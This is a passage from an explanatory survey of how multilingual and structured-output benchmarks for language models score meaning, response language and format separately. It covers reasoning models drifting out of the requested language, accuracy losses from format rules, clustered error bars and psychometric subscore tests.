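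A source text in the response language helps more than an instruction in that language, by 4.9 points. One plausible reason is that the model can reuse words from the source. The Spanish-speaking employee who needs a Chinese summary of an English email thread is working with three different languages. If the employee wrote the instruction in English, the prompt would still contain no Chinese and, on these averages, the change wouldn't help. If the employee could write the instruction in Chinese, that might add about four points.

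Tasks in which all three languages differ score 1.1 points higher than those in which only the response differs, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.2. Twelve models did better when all three differed, seven did worse and one was about level, so Zhan and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about whether a third language makes a task easier or harder. They conclude only that the number of mismatches is not enough to predict difficulty.

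### More languages and newer models

Zhan and colleagues describe MTM-Bench as a diagnostic tool, not a general ranking of multilingual models. Its three languages are all widely used, its texts are short and invented, and each model gave only one answer per test case, with optional reasoning modes off. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the table. Later studies with separate scores test some of these limits, but none repeats the full design with newer models.

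The finding about response language doesn't hold for every kind of task. In the multiple-choice test that Yeom and colleagues ran, accuracy differed by only 2.6 points between requested response languages, compared with 19.8 points between English and Hindi questions. The models had to begin with an option letter and the scorer read only that letter, so the response language could have little effect on accuracy, as in MTM-Bench's extraction items. Response language mattered much more on short free-text questions about particular cultures, where it accounted for 30.4% of the differences in accuracy that a statistical model could explain, second only to the culture asked about, at 39.1%.

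Their study also shows how a language score can change the interpretation of an accuracy score. In a sample the researchers checked, only 61.4% of answers were in the requested language, and when that language was English, only 34.0% were. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, models were more accurate when the question was in English. When the researchers kept only the answers in the requested language, the advantage shifted from English questions to English responses. If they hadn't recorded the language of each response, they would have attributed to the question's language an effect that was partly due to the response's language.

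For newer models, the closest evidence comes from BabelArena, an agent benchmark by Kuang and colleagues. Its language score is the share of attempts in which all user-facing text is in the right language. The table shows task success and the language score for DeepPlanning, a set of travel and shopping tasks, and their plain averages across all four of BabelArena's component benchmarks.

| Model | DeepPlanning: success | DeepPlanning: language | All four: success | All four: language |
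|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 46.0% | 75.8% | 49.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41.6% | 57.5% | 42.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.2% | 61.8% | 47.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 22.5% | 90.0% | 41.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% | 74.3% | 41.5% | 89.8% |

On these averages, Qwen-3.8-Max completes the most tasks but has the lowest language score. Its lead in task success is doubtful, because in the paper's breakdown by language it completes only about 47.8% of tasks, just behind Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6-Terra has the highest language score in both breakdowns.

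The paper doesn't report how many attempts met both requirements, but the two scores limit the possible range. On DeepPlanning, between 21.8% and 46.0% of Qwen-3.8-Max's attempts met both, compared with between 12.5% and 22.5% of GPT-5.6-Terra's. So Qwen-3.8-Max is very probably the better choice even for a user who insists on the right language throughout.

Many of the language failures are also mild. Kuang and colleagues read 20 of the inconsistent DeepPlanning attempts, and in 13 of them an English phrase such as "Let me compile a travel plan now" introduced the plan. In a sample of 2,000 inconsistent attempts, 91.2% of the switches were into English.

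Success and language scores both fall in languages with fewer resources for training models, such as Khmer and Telugu, but by different amounts for each model. Compared with the best-resourced languages, Claude Opus 4.8 loses 6.5 points on success and 3.7 on language, while Gemini 3.1 Pro loses 9.5 and 14.8. BabelArena translates the request, the tools and most of the surrounding material into the same language, so it can't show which of these causes the losses.

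Safety tests that use a single label have a similar problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports an automated audit of the harmless answers that four small models gave to harmful requests when told to answer in Chinese or Hindi. The audit classed only 40.0% of these answers as genuine refusals and 51.5% as unusable or as excuses about language.

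Voice systems can also make audible errors. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice systems in 4,500 simulated customer-service calls across six languages. Grok completed the most tasks in every language, 75.1% on average, but only 52.3% of what it said outside English was both naturally worded and free of serious audible errors, the lowest share of the five. A version of GPT with a high reasoning setting had the highest share, 67.5%, and completed 55.7% of the tasks.

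Grok's lead might be smaller with human callers. The simulated caller read a transcript of the agent's words instead of hearing them, so a mispronounced date could not cause a task to fail. Grok's calls also lasted almost 25 minutes on average, about twice as long as the others'.

Separate scores also help explain the results for individual languages. Ray and colleagues combined five kinds of conversational failure into one interaction score, which was 12.6 points lower in Korean than in English and 11.8 points lower in Mandarin. Tool errors were more common in both languages than in English, but the other main problem differed. In Korean, the systems failed to respond properly in 46.3% of calls, compared with 27.8% in English. In Mandarin, they talked over the caller in 90.9% of calls, compared with 78.0% in English. A system that waits longer before speaking might improve the Mandarin calls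 but make the Korean ones worse.

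## When one score rises because another falls

A model can get more answers right and become less useful at the same time. If it solves more mathematics problems by switching from Bengali to English, a benchmark that checks only the final number records an improvement, even though a student who reads only Bengali can no longer follow the answer. Similarly, format rules may make a model's answers tidier but its reasoning worse.

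### Harder problems and the switch away from Bengali

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, tested three ordinary models and five *reasoning models*, which write out their working before answering. The problems came from *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics benchmark in 18 languages with 125 problems at each of four levels.

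| Level | Type of problem | Share of the text that is words, not formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Low | School word problems | 97.4% |
| Medium | University exercises, entrance exams, easier competitions | 43.5% |
| High | Selective competitions | 55.7% |
| Top | Olympiads and advanced mathematics | 54.7% |

Shafique and Marchisio used eight of the languages. They prompted the model in the language of each problem to think and answer in that language. They then split each response into reasoning and answer and identified the language of each part. Their language score for the answer is the same as language correctness, and they scored accuracy independently of both language checks.

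The table shows what happened to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, between the low and medium levels.

| Language | Accuracy | Reasoning in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% → 50.9% | 97.9% → 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% → 35.7% | 89.9% → 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% → 41.9% | 99.2% → 11.7% |

The share of answers in the expected language also fell, from 98.1% to 0.5% for Bengali and from 85.3% to 1.6% for Swahili. At least 45.6% of responses on the Bengali test were therefore both correct and in Bengali at the low level, compared with at most 0.5% at the medium level.

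Shafique and Marchisio suggest that accuracy holds up or rises because the model switches to a language that dominates its internal processing. That is plausible, but the two levels contain different problems. The low level consists of word problems, which a model with poor Swahili may not understand, while more than half of the text at the medium level is formulas, which look the same in every language. Accuracy might therefore have risen even if the model had not switched languages. The Bengali gain is also small, about four problems out of 125.

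A direct test would have the model solve the same medium-level problems in Swahili twice, once with its reasoning held to Swahili and once with its reasoning steered into English. To test the other explanation, researchers could rewrite the problems with more words and fewer formulas and see whether accuracy falls.

One of the study's checks comes close to the first test. Shafique and Marchisio allowed the model to reason in any language and required only the answer to be in the language of the problem. Average accuracy was 35.3%, no better than the 36.5% under the original instruction. But the model was already not following the original instruction on many of the harder problems, so the new one may have changed little. Even under the new instruction, fewer than 90% of answers at the top difficulty level were in the right language for six of the eight languages.

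### Models without a collapse

Shafique and Marchisio count a *breakdown* when a language score falls by at least 30 points from one level to the next.

| Model | Average accuracy | Languages with a breakdown in reasoning | Languages with a breakdown in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.3% | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.5% | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
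| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 42.7% | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32.5% | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 62.3% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The three ordinary models had no breakdowns in their answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had none either, and it was the most accurate of the eight models, so harder problems don't inevitably push a model's answers into the wrong language.

But a count of zero can mislead, because a score that starts near zero can't fall by 30 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any level, and it also often used English or Chinese for Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu problems. It then translated its conclusion, and at the top level at least 90% of its answers were in the right language for each of the eight languages. OLMo-3-7B-Think also reasoned almost entirely in other languages when the problem was in Arabic, French, Swahili or Telugu,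 but its answers were not reliably in the language of the problem.

Compressing a model can have a similar effect even when the problems stay the same. *Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. After quantization with AutoRound, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 40.2% on the Russian problems, up from 37.6%, but the share of its reasoning in Russian fell from 88.9% to 63.5%. The accuracy gain is small enough to be chance, but the drop in Russian reasoning, which the accuracy score doesn't show, is far larger than the variation between runs.

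### What it costs to control the reasoning language

Steering a model's reasoning into a chosen language gives better evidence about cause and effect, because the questions stay the same. Qi, Chen and colleagues did this for six open models in 11 languages (*When Models Reason in Your Language*, 2025). They began the model's reasoning with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", written in the chosen language, and let the model continue.

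The table compares an ordinary instruction (first figure) with this method (second figure). AIME is a hard American school competition, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MGSM contains school word problems.

| Model | AIME: reasoning in the requested language | AIME: accuracy | GPQA: accuracy | MGSM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
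| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

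Qi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy loss shrinks as models grow, but on AIME this is true only in relative terms. The two 32B models lost about a third of their correct answers and the smaller ones lost 44% to 52%, but Skywork-OR1 32B lost the most percentage points. The only gain was by R1-Distill 32B on MGSM, where the model already used the requested language 94.0% of the time, so steering had little to change.

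The size of the drop also depends on the language. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered four models by supplying only the first word or phrase of the reasoning, such as "Okay" for English. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. The last column shows the difference for one of the models, QwQ-32B.

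| Question language | Accuracy, reasoning in English | Accuracy, reasoning in the question's language | QwQ-32B: advantage of English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | 0.6 |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | 2.4 |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | −1.0 |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | 2.8 |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | 19.2 |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | 12.2 |

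These results make the explanation from Shafique and Marchisio more credible, since the models answered more than twice as many of the same Swahili questions correctly when they reasoned in English. But the results also support the other explanation. Even when reasoning in English, the models solved only 57.4% of the Swahili problems, compared with 87.7% of the Chinese ones, so they probably had trouble reading the questions (some of which Google Translate may have garbled).

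QwQ-32B loses almost no accuracy in five of the seven languages. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how much a model has been trained to reason in a language, rather than reflecting a general conflict between accuracy and using the user's language. On questions about particular cultures, *Language Matters* found small gains from using the local language in some regions, such as 2.9 points in Oceania.

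### Errors that begin with translation

Reasoning in English can introduce errors of its own, because the model must first translate the question, at least implicitly. If it mistranslates a Telugu word for "each" as "total", the answer will be wrong even if the algebra is right. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to examine the wrong answers that QwQ-32B gave after reasoning in English. On MGSM, GPT-4o-mini attributed 77% of the errors to translation in the languages with the least training data, and 30% in those with the most. On GPQA, the corresponding shares were 44% and 33%.

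These are shares of the wrong answers only. If a model got 10 of 100 questions wrong, a share of 77% would mean about eight translation errors. Reasoning in the language of the question might avoid those eight but cause more errors elsewhere. Saji and colleagues found that reasoning in English was generally more accurate, by a wider margin on the harder test. The attributions are also a judge's opinion about what would have happened. Still, they suggest that translation errors remove part of the advantage of reasoning in English, and that a model with better Telugu could recover it.

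### Keeping the answer in the user's language

A user who never reads the reasoning needs only the answer in the right language, and requiring only that lowers accuracy much less than requiring the reasoning in that language too. In *MMATH*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 3,000 worked problems in three ways and tested it on 374 problems in ten languages.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Reasoning in the question's language | Answer in the question's language |
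|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Everything in English | 62.4% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| Everything in the question's language | 61.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| English reasoning, answer in the question's language | 66.7% | 10.0% | 97.6% |

Training entirely in English more than doubled accuracy but put about 40% of the answers in the wrong language, a problem that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. The last method was even more accurate and kept nearly all the answers in the right language. It scored 5.3 points higher than training entirely in the question's language, which is roughly how much accuracy is lost when the model reasons in a language the user can read.

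Even a plain instruction sometimes improves both language and accuracy scores. When Luo and colleagues told R1-Distill 32B to think in English and answer in the language of the question, the share of answers in the right language rose from 45.1% to 74.6%, and accuracy from 67.0% to 68.8%. The 7B version gained 9 points on language but lost 2 on accuracy.

Whether readable reasoning is worth a lower score elsewhere depends on who uses it. A teacher in Dhaka who wants to show a class how to solve a problem needs the steps in Bengali. Anyone who can't read English also needs the steps in a language they can read if they want to check the model's work.

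### Rewards for staying in one language

Developers face the same choice when they train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for staying in the user's language, so the model may drift into whichever language works best. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that the R1-Distill models learned from, describes an added reward for language consistency. To measure its effect, the developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were comparable, and coding results were slightly worse with the reward. The developers accepted the loss because people prefer output they can read.

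This drop is much smaller than those Qi and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ. The reward shapes the model over many training steps, while steering forces an already trained model into a language it would not otherwise use. The comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* also doesn't show how much the reward would lower scores in Swahili or Telugu.

*Think Natively* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Its model, M-Thinker-1.5B, also has a reward for using the right language. Without that reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. Selecting the most accurate version would therefore have meant choosing the one that answered only in English.

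### The claim that format rules harm reasoning

The dispute over format began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the *Language Matters* researchers. It reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, and that stricter rules generally did more harm. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The schema required one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

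| Model | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

These large drops don't all have the same cause. In the study, 60.1% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K could not be parsed, so much of its apparent loss was probably due to broken formatting rather than bad arithmetic. Only 0.13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers had parsing errors, so parsing can't explain its loss.

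On another task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field every time in OpenAI's JSON mode, the strictest setting. Language models write from left to right, so it gave each answer before working it out. The answers really were worse, but a schema that fixed the order of the fields could have prevented this.

The study also found that a strict format sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash did considerably better in JSON mode on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses. Tam, Wu and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced mistakes in choosing one.

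Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for structured output, disputed the study's main conclusion in *Say What You Mean*. A second reply, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), calls his rebuttal very compelling for LLaMA 3 8B and attributes that model's results mostly to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model to extract the answers. As its title indicates, though, it still holds that structured output can hurt performance. Kurt's company has a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can check objections about prompts and scoring by rerunning the tests.

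### Separating the prompt from the constraint

Later studies distinguish between asking for a format and enforcing it. *Constrained decoding* enforces a format by blocking every token that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested both steps on ten models and four formats. They define the tax as

Format tax = performance in free text − performance in the required format

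Asking six open models for a format, with its rules and some examples in the prompt, lowered their accuracy on mathematics, science and logic by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format without enforcement.

Lee and colleagues also found that their own scoring program for MATH-500 systematically missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, much as exact match had underrated reasoning models in the Bengali comparison. When they replaced the program with an LLM judge, the measured tax shrank but did not disappear.

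Their writing test gives stronger evidence of a real loss. Qwen3-32B's essays scored 6.8 points lower when it had to write them in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. The judge might have disliked the markup, so the researchers removed it and had the judge score the remaining text. The loss was then 7.8 points, which means the writing itself was worse. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text to LaTeX afterwards, the loss was only 0.5 points, so most of the loss came from writing and formatting at the same time.

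Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable conclusion about enforcement. They prove that, if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer obeys the format, a constraint can't lower the chance of that answer:

Chance with constraint = chance without it ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at one step of the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by them never lowers the chance of that answer. In tests on the last-letter task that used the same reasoning with and without constraints, the constraints raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

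The proof relies on counting a correct answer in the wrong form as wrong. Suppose the right option is B, and a model that has finished reasoning has a 60% chance of replying "B", a 20% chance of "C" and a 20% chance of "The answer is B". A constraint that permits only a single letter removes the last reply and rescales the others, so the chance of "B" rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

| What counts as correct | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
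|---|---|---|
| Only the bare letter B | 60% | 75% |
| Any reply that chooses B | 80% | 75% |

The same constraint appears to raise the score by 15 points under the first rule and lower it by 5 under the second. This may partly explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about enforcement. When Lee and colleagues couldn't parse an answer in the required format, they searched the text for it in other ways, so an unconstrained model could still get credit for a badly formatted answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for an answer they couldn't extract. Lee and colleagues' method is therefore closer to measuring meaning correctness, and Nguyen and colleagues' is closer to measuring joint success.

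The studies agree more about how format affects reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept that models can do worse when they reason inside JSON than when they reason freely, and their proof doesn't rule this out, because it holds the reasoning fixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that structure does harm mainly when it applies during the reasoning and the task is near the limit of the model's ability. It describes structured output as safe on tasks that a model gets right more than 90% of the time without a format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, after which it has to follow the format.

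Enforcing a format can still greatly reduce a particular model's accuracy. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano solved 88.9% of the MATH-500 problems in free text and lost only 2.7 points when asked for XML, another structured format. When the software enforced the XML, accuracy fell by 59.4 points. Enforced JSON caused no such drop, so the problem was specific to this model and certain formats. A developer who measured only the share of valid XML could have mistaken the change for an improvement.

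## How far differences between the separate scores can be trusted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tie on joint success in MTM-Bench, but Sonnet scores higher on meaning and Flash-Lite scores higher on format. Gaps like these can come from differences between the models, mistakes in the scoring, or the particular questions in the test. Anyone choosing a model by its separate scores needs to know how large a gap scoring mistakes and the choice of questions could produce alone.

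### What the human audit found

Members of the MTM-Bench team checked two samples of scored answers by hand. The first was 1,022 borderline answers that Zhan and colleagues had flagged for closer review while developing the scoring. The second was 300 answers they drew at random from the unflagged ones. For each answer, the auditors read the test item, the answer and the three automatic verdicts, and overruled any verdict they thought wrong.

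| Sample | Answers | At least one verdict overturned | Joint success changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,022 | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Routine | 300 | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The routine sample is the better guide to the benchmark as a whole. Its 7.3% correction rate is based on only 22 corrected answers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 11%. All 22 corrections also changed the joint verdict. This error rate is large compared with the differences between neighbouring models in the ranking, 16 of 19 of which are below 2 points. Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in an average, but the published counts don't separate them, so the direction of any remaining bias is unknown.

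The auditors saw the automatic verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how often two auditors working independently would reach the same verdict, so some of the 22 corrections may be differences of opinion. For example, if a model reports that the workshop is now in Room 327 but omits that it will still take place, one careful reader might accept the update and another might not.

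### Scoring errors that differ between languages

In the flagged sample, the auditors agreed with all three verdicts on 86.9% of English answers, 80.4% of Spanish answers and 78.8% of Chinese answers. Like the unequal format failures in the Bengali comparison, unequal scoring errors can bias a comparison between languages. If a scorer wrongly fails a share *f* of the good answers and wrongly passes a share *g* of the bad ones, then

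Measured score = true score × (1 − f) + (1 − true score) × g

Suppose a model gets the meaning right in 90% of its answers in both English and Chinese, and the scorer never passes a bad answer. If the scorer wrongly fails 2% of the good English answers and 8% of the good Chinese ones, the measured scores are 88.2% and 82.8%, a gap of 5.4 points that comes entirely from the scorer's errors.

The audit can't show how much of the 9.1-point gap in meaning scores between English and Chinese responses comes from the scorer, because flagged answers are harder to score than most and the published results for the routine sample are not broken down by language.

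The Spanish agreement rate is weaker evidence than the other two. The auditors had no native Spanish speaker on the team, so they compared Spanish answers with the reference conditions and scoring rules using the same machine translation tools that had helped to create the Spanish items. That is probably adequate for checking a room number, but less so for irony and understatement, which translation can easily spoil. If the Spanish version of an essay lost its irony, a model that took the praise at face value would get a 0 because of a fault in the test.

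### Ninety questions in 27 versions

Each model gave 2,430 answers, but they come from only 90 base items. An item with a confusing sequence of deadlines is probably confusing in many of its 27 versions, so they aren't 27 independent pieces of evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for this. The *standard error* measures how far an average would typically vary from one random set of similar questions to another. For n independent verdicts of 1 or 0 with average p, it is

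SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For related questions, Miller adds a term for every pair of answers in the same group:

Clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different answers in one group. If the two scores tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller's example is MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Its standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the translations.

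Zhan and colleagues use a *clustered bootstrap* for the same purpose. They draw 90 times at random from the 90 base items, with repeats allowed, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps all 27 of its versions and every model's answers. They recalculate the result, repeat the process many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

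These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. They don't account for the choice of models, or for scoring errors, because the program reuses the automatic verdicts.

The range between the best and worst language can't be negative, so its interval will lie above zero even if language makes no difference. The interval of 0.6 to 3.3 points for the language of the instruction therefore doesn't prove that it has an effect. In the regression, which is more informative, Spanish instructions changed joint success by +1.1 points compared with English ones (interval −0.5 to 2.6), and Chinese instructions changed it by −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2), so neither effect is clearly different from zero. The response language has a clear effect, at −10.8 points for Spanish (−14.7 to −7.0) and −11.3 for Chinese (−15.3 to −7.3).

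### Which gaps between models are large enough

The paper's main table of models has no error bars, but Miller's figures allow a rough estimate. They imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same MGSM problem. If the versions of an MTM-Bench item are equally correlated, grouping them multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 26 × 0.28), or about 2.9. The table of margins uses 95% confidence and also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results on the same items. This correlation makes the estimated difference between the models more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard questions.

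| Comparison | Gap (points) | Margin if answers were independent | Margin with grouped versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint success: Qwen3-Max over DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8 | ±1.5 | ±4.3 |
| Joint success: GPT-5.4-mini over GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | ±1.6 | ±4.5 |
| Language: Flash-Lite over Sonnet | 1.4 | ±1.0 | ±2.8 |
| Format: Flash-Lite over Sonnet | 3.8 | ±1.2 | ±3.4 |
| Meaning: Sonnet over Flash-Lite | 5.4 | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |
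| Format: Flash-Lite over GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.5 | ±1.2 | ±3.5 |
| Meaning: GPT-5.3-Codex over Flash-Lite | 6.6 | ±1.2 | ±3.4 |

On these assumptions, the test can't establish which model is best, or that GPT-5.4-mini is better than the larger version. The contrast between Codex and Flash-Lite is probably real, but it may be exaggerated because Zhan and colleagues singled out these two models for their unusual scores, and unusual scores are often partly due to luck. Sonnet's lead on meaning also looks real, while Flash-Lite's lead on format is borderline. Other researchers could use the scored answers to measure the two correlations assumed here.

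Whether these margins matter depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first but not the second. Qwen3-Max beat DeepSeek-R1 on these 90 items, but that is weak evidence that it would do so on other similar items. Many researchers still don't state this distinction. *evalci* (2026), a description of software for calculating such margins, notes that most of the literature has reported scores without error bars.

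### Whether the three scores measure different things

A buyer would learn little more from three scores than from one if models that do well on meaning always did equally well on language and format. The table shows the correlations between the published component scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

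| Pair of scores | All 20 models | The 15 models above 86% on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and language | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Language and format | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Meaning and format | 0.56 | −0.25 |

As with the rank correlations, the high values in the first column come largely from the two MiniMax models and the two weakest LLaMA models. The scores seem much more distinct among the 15 stronger models, but the negative figure there is poor evidence that getting the meaning right comes at the expense of format. With 15 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.68 to 0.30. The correlation shrinks to about −0.08 if the three models below 90% on meaning are also left out. Keeping only strong models also narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken correlations, and setting the cut-off after seeing the scores can influence the result. Even large correlations are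 uncertain in small samples. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports one of 0.64 across eight models, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two scores measure the same skill. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size can create correlations between benchmark scores in the same way. He finds that the general ability that statistical methods extract from these scores is often little more than a proxy for size.

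Negative correlations are just as ambiguous. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that, among models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, scores on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, correlated negatively with scores on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (reasoning over long texts). The paper suggests that the skills may be partly incompatible. The mix of models could also explain the correlations, if some developers trained mainly for instruction following and others mainly for knowledge.

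### Haberman's test for subscores

Educational testing has faced this problem for decades. Exam boards often report a total along with *subscores* for parts of the exam, such as mathematics and science, and students use the subscores to decide what to study. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the *true subscore* better than the total does. The true subscore is the average a person would get on that part over many equivalent exams.

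Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the calculation. It uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that simply gives everyone the average:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction ÷ variance of the true subscore)

For a prediction from the subscore itself, PRMSE equals the subscore's *reliability*, the correlation between results on two equivalent versions of the exam. For a prediction from the total, it is

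PRMSE from total = (correlation of true subscore and true total)² × reliability of total

Their worked example is a fifth-grade test with 55 questions on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The total score has a reliability of 0.87.

| Subscore | Reliability | Squared correlation with true total | PRMSE from total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 0.85 | 0.997 | 0.87 |
| Comprehension | 0.59 | 0.901 | 0.78 |

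Neither subscore adds value, because the value in the last column is higher than the reliability in both rows. The total is a better guide to a child's comprehension than the comprehension score is.

Acting on a low subscore can lead people to work on the wrong thing. Sinharay and colleagues built short versions of a test for future primary school teachers, with ten questions each in mathematics and science. Of the 384 candidates who scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science on one version, only 68% did better in mathematics than in science on another, even though their first scores seemed to show a clear need for science lessons.

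Such failures are common. A survey of 25 operational tests found that 16 had no subscore that added value. As a rule of thumb, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the others below about 0.85, after correction for unreliability. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut for test designers:

Value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

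A ratio above 1 favours reporting the subscore. If the corrected correlation is 0.9, for example, the reliability has to exceed about 0.89.

### Applying the test to MTM-Bench

Applications of Haberman's formula to language models are hard to find, but the published MTM-Bench scores allow a rough trial. The 20 models take the place of the students, and the total is the sum of the three component scores. The reliabilities of the component scores are unknown, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.90 for each.

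| Score | Assumed reliability | PRMSE from total | Adds value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.96 | No |
| Format | 0.90 | 0.75 | Yes |

The meaning and format scores pass because they differ most from each other. The language score fails because the total score predicts it so well. To pass, language would need a reliability above about 0.95, compared with about 0.82 for meaning and about 0.78 for format.

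This is only an illustration. The formula assumes that random errors in one subscore are unrelated to those in another, but in MTM-Bench all three scores come from the same answers, so one empty answer can lower all of them. Without the four weak models, the scores would be more distinct, but the remaining models score so similarly that reliability would probably fall.

Haberman's test also measures only whether a score helps to tell test-takers apart. Suppose every model added an unwanted explanation to exactly 20% of its answers. They would all have a format score of 80%, so the score wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But developers could still use it to find a fault worth fixing, and users would know that a fifth of the answers might break their software. A language score can be useful in the same way even if it fails the test.

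### Subject scores in other benchmarks

The closest counterpart for language models uses different statistical methods. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave language models the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject areas, and analysed the results of 29 models on 428 questions. To see what chance alone would produce, they simulated models with a single general ability.

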